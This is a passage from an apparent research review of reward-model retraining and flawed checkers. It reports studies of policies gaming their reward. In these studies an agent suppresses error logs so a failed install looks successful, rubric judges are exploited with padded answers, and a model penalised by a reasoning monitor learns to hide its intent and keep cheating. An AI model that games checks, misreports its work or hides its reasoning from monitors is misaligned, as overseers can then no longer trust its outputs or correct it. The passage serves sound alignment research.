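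But careful labels on earlier answers don't protect the reward model from later ones. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and the policy trained against it still misled the evaluators. Careful labelling helps the loop only if the labellers judge the current policy's answers in every round, which costs much more.

Other models can also help labellers by splitting a task into smaller parts, writing tests, criticising an answer or debating one another. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. The helper models also have blind spots, as did the reward models that supplied automatic labels in earlier experiments, and the labeller may share them.

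Better labels therefore shrink the set of intents that the retraining loop can't distinguish. How much they shrink it depends on whether the labeller could discover the differences between those intents, even with unlimited time.

### What the labeller never sees

Sometimes the relevant facts are hidden from the labellers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses labellers who observe only part of what a system did and guess the rest.

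An agent installs a program, and the labeller sees only the log. A working installation is worth 10 and a failed one 0. A failure normally leaves an error in the log, but the agent can suppress it. When the log is clean, the labeller thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked and scores it 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a hidden failure earns 9 instead of 0. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes its work look better than it is.

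Training can also reward an agent for wasting the user's time to reassure the labeller. Suppose the agent can add a long demonstration that removes all doubt but takes user time worth half a point. The labeller gives a successful installation 9.5 with the demonstration and 9 without it, so training favours the demonstration, even though the installation is worth 10 without it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

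A developer might try to correct for the labeller's guesses. If G is the true worth of an outcome, the label for a clean log is

L(clean log) = 0.9 × G(success) + 0.1 × G(hidden failure)

A designer who values success at 10 and hidden failure at 0 gets a label of 9, and so does a designer who cares only about a tidy log and values both at 9. One label can't determine two unknown values, even if the developer knows the 90% exactly and collects the label a million times. Lang and colleagues prove that a correct model of the labeller's beliefs is sometimes enough to recover the true values, but that in other cases the ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the developer collects. Showing the labeller something else would help. In this example, checking once whether the program runs would distinguish the two designers.

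### Explaining an imperfect chooser

Even a labeller who sees everything can choose badly, and then the developer has to separate what the labeller wants from the labeller's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choices alone can't do this. Take a labeller who always picks the longer answer. At least three explanations fit:

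- The labeller wants long answers and chooses well.
- The labeller wants correct answers and mistakes length for correctness.
- The labeller wants short answers and always picks the opposite of what they want.

More choices of the same kind won't decide between these, because all three predict every choice. A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity doesn't help much here. Measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any full explanation, made up of the labeller's values and their way of choosing, also determines the choices, so

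K(choices) ≤ K(true explanation) + c₁

There is also a trivial explanation, in which the labeller wants exactly what they choose and never errs. Describing it takes only a description of the choices and a short fixed addition:

K(trivial explanation) ≤ K(choices) + c₂

Together, these give

K(trivial explanation) ≤ K(true explanation) + c₁ + c₂

The constants don't depend on the labeller, so the trivial explanation is never much more complex than the true one. To choose between them, the developer needs assumptions, from a source other than the choices, about people's values or mistakes.

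Standard reward modelling uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that labellers' mistakes are random and that the worse answer wins less often than the better one. The formula has no term for a consistent mistake, so if labellers consistently choose the longer answer, the trained model gives longer answers higher scores.

### Does prior knowledge settle it?

A second reply to the indistinguishable-intents argument is that reward models usually start as language models, which already favour sensible readings of the labels because they were trained on a vast amount of text, much of it about what people value. For example, people often write that invented sources are bad, and few say that they want them.

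This kind of knowledge meets the need that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it adds assumptions about values that the labels can't supply. The two designers at the start of this section would still get the same outcome, since their loops start with the same prior knowledge. But if most real designers resemble the second one, a prior that favours her intent would work well for most of them.

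Whether the prior survives training depends on how the reward model explains the labels. An idealised learner might start with odds of 99 to 1 that the designer objects to invented sources. Suppose it assumes that labellers approve such answers 95% of the time if she doesn't object and 70% of the time if she does. Each approval then multiplies the odds that she doesn't object by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After 16 approvals in a row, the learner considers it more likely than not that she doesn't object.

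Now suppose the learner allows for labellers who can't detect invented sources and approve them 95% of the time whether or not people want them. The approvals then carry no information about what people want, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however many the learner sees. The learner therefore needs prior knowledge of both what people want and which mistakes labellers make. Ordinary reward-model training supplies knowledge of what people want through pretraining, but it doesn't explicitly model labellers' mistakes.

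The experimental results are mixed. Beigi and colleagues built a detector that shows a reward model can retain relevant information that its scores don't reflect, though the detector may miss failures that come from the preference data. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on a policy's activations. It had scored 99.3% at detecting flawed programs from a deliberately backdoored model, where 50% is chance, but it did little better than chance on the policy that had learned through ordinary training to mislead people.

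### When the intent itself changes

Designers can have trouble conveying what they want, and what they want can also change as they grade outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that helps developers write criteria for judging a language model's outputs, and studied nine practitioners as they used it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to add and reinterpret criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift.

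In reward model retraining, a counterexample can change the specification, whereas in program synthesis it eliminates a candidate program and leaves the specification alone. Suppose a designer asks for short answers and then reads a short medical answer that omits a warning. She may decide that she also wants warnings, even if they make answers longer. She then patches the checker to match her revised stated intent, although the answer wasn't an exploit by her original criteria and the labeller applied those correctly.

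Old labels become a problem when the designer's criteria change. If a loop collects 1,000 comparisons per round and the criteria change before round 4, 3,000 of the 4,000 comparisons collected by the end of that round follow the old standard. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all past comparisons, but their labeller was a gold reward model whose criteria were fixed. A designer would have to relabel the old comparisons that the change affects, or discard them and risk losing patches for earlier exploits.

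Criteria drift also weakens the indistinguishable-intents argument in one respect. The argument treats an intent as a complete ranking of answers that exists before the loop starts. If the designer forms part of her intent by reading outputs, the policy's choice of outputs can influence the intent that the loop is supposed to match. Her newest labels would agree with the policy's answers whether she had come to understand her goals better or had got used to polished answers with invented sources.

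One way to check whether a change in the designer's grading reflects her intent is to have her regrade a fixed set of old answers without seeing her earlier grades. The set should include some answers that no policy in the loop wrote. If she now cares whether medical answers include a warning, for example, her grades of old medical answers should change too, including those by human writers. If she has become more lenient only towards answers in the current policy's style, she should be more suspicious of the change.

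### Comparing a flawed checker with an exact one

All these failures involve a gap between the designer's intent and what the loop can observe, so measuring the gap requires information from outside the loop. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robots' behaviour, identifies three ways that researchers validate a checker: its agreement with human labels, the performance of a policy trained on it, and its behaviour when something searches for its errors. The survey treats human verdicts as the closest available label to the intended task, though costly and sometimes inconsistent. But agreement with human labels can't reveal a mistake that the checker and the labellers share, and the other two methods need some standard of good performance.

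*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can compute the intended standard exactly. A policy has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, which gives 124,416 possible requests. For each request, the program works out which features determined the decision. The exact score rewards an explanation for citing those features and penalises it for citing others.

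The team then built flawed checkers and trained 4-billion-parameter policies against each one for 150 steps. The exact checker also scored every answer, but its scores did not affect training in these runs. The starting policy scored 0.731 on the exact measure, and training on the exact score raised this to an average of 0.871.

One flawed checker rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing more features never lowers that score, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. One explanation late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. A second checker, which rewarded citing the relevant features but did not penalise citing others, gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

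Other flaws had different effects. A checker that looked only at whether the policy named the right decision gave full marks almost immediately, so the remaining 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing. Random errors slowed or reversed learning, depending on how frequent they were. An outdated checker with one rule missing still ranked explanations nearly correctly, so it did no measurable harm, even though that rule affected about 10% of decisions.

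These results suggest that consistently over-rating something the policy can easily do is especially dangerous. This fits the earlier argument that an exploit's score and reachability matter more than the number of exploits. Arunkumar and colleagues could also predict the type of failure before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality, then measured each checker's probability of preferring the worse of two explanations (its selection error) and whether it scored too high or too low on average.

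Selection error is a useful warning, but like any average over all answers, it can improve while the policy's answer gets worse. In run 1 of the five-answer example, selection error falls from 0.7 to 0.55, counting a tie as half an error. Even a table that copied the labeller perfectly would have an error of 0.3, because the labeller ranks E above B, C and D.

The size of the damage also varied widely. With a second implementation, the padding exploit lowered the true score in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the difference. The experiment covers one unusual task and small models, and it gives stronger evidence that the direction of a checker's errors matters than it does for any formula predicting the harm.

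### Auditing with better judgements

Few tasks have an exact checker, but developers may be able to get a more trustworthy judgement on a sample of answers. If an expert with plenty of time audits 100 randomly chosen answers that the usual checker accepted, the estimated share of wrong answers is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved most of the wrong answers they saw, and even an audit this small could have shown that approval was rising while correctness was not.

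Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training as well as to measure it. Their method adds a step that makes the wrong answers found in audits less likely. It first removes the part of that step that would change how fast the checker's acceptance rate grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so reducing the wrong ones without changing the growth in acceptance raises the correct ones by the same amount. This is guaranteed only if the audits cover every wrong answer the policy gives, or at least enough of them to push the policy in the right direction.

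The method was tested on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

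Auditing a quarter was nearly as good as auditing everything because there was essentially one exploit, copying the hint, so every audit that found it corrected the same behavior. A policy with many different exploits would need audits that covered each kind. The auditors in this experiment also never made mistakes. A developer whose auditors miss invented sources has the same problem as the two designers.

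### Judges the policy never trained against

For open-ended answers, developers increasingly use other language models as auditors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, each with a rubric that listed weighted criteria. A language model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the answers separately and did not affect training.

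Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly counted as met and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, as the policy increasingly learned to satisfy the judge without satisfying the criteria. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

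The difference also appeared on an external medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the other policy kept improving.

So far, this supports the reply that better labelling helps. But the team then tested whether answers that met the rubric were better overall. On the medical questions, with the stronger training judge, the outside judges preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

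About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised faults. Designers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but listing every way it could be bloated, misleading or subtly false is much harder. Even a judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would have led the policy away from what the designers wanted. The shortage of penalties is a plausible cause, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the rubrics. They cite earlier work arguing that rubrics written before training miss problems that emerge only as the policy changes.

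The team also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They sampled answers with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric. As training makes the policy follow the rubric by default, the two likelihoods converge. With the weak judge, they stopped converging in mid-training, close to when the outside judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising.

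This signal doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof that the training record can't reveal wrong answers, because the proof considers every possible truth, including perverse ones, while the signal relies on the policy's own understanding of the rubric's text. It is perhaps the best evidence here that prior knowledge can favour the intended reading. But it tracks the rubric, so it wouldn't reveal that the rubric omitted conciseness.

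Independent judges can be fooled too. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, but the team does not rule out that the panel and the training judges make some of the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, describes an experiment in which policies exploited judges that scored answers directly, regardless of the judges' size. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies instead exploited the gold judge, which was supposed to measure true quality. The policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons according to the gold judge, which a developer would normally take as a success.

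The same review reports that in another experiment, an auditing agent flagged all six exploited runs without knowledge of the training judge. Six runs are too few to establish how reliable such an agent is. To test detectors more systematically, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants biases in a judge, so researchers know which exploits to look for. Detectors that work on these biases may still fail on flaws that arise by themselves, as Wen and colleagues' method did after working on a deliberately planted one.

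### Do policies and checkers converge on shared blind spots?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues claim that policies and evaluators adapt to one another, "often converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". If this is right, each round of retraining would make failures harder to detect. The survey cites two studies for the claim, but neither shows that this happens.

One is Wolf and colleagues' experiment, in which the gap between the reward model and its labeller shrank each round in the best configuration. The labeller was also a gold model, so it and the reward model couldn't share a blind spot. Elsewhere in the survey, Wang and colleagues accurately summarise the study as evidence that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing returns.

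The other is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025). As the survey describes it, a monitor that read a model's written reasoning was good at detecting cheating on programming tasks. When training penalised the model for what the monitor detected, the model could learn to hide its intentions and go on cheating. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to misbehave in ways a monitor misses. But only the policy adapted in this account, and the claim about convergence also requires the checker to change over repeated rounds and settle on the same errors.

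The argument about the two designers does support a narrower claim, that retraining preserves the blind spots that the reward model shares with the labeller. Wen and colleagues show that real labellers can overrate answers in the way this requires. If only the reward model has the blind spot, the labeller's next judgement corrects it once the policy gives an answer that the reward model overrates.

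None of these studies tested whether the survey is right to say "often". Testing this would take several rounds of retraining on labels from people working under realistic limits, with careful experts auditing each round's answers. If the share of wrong answers that both the reward model and the ordinary labellers approve rose from round to round, the survey's claim would have direct support.
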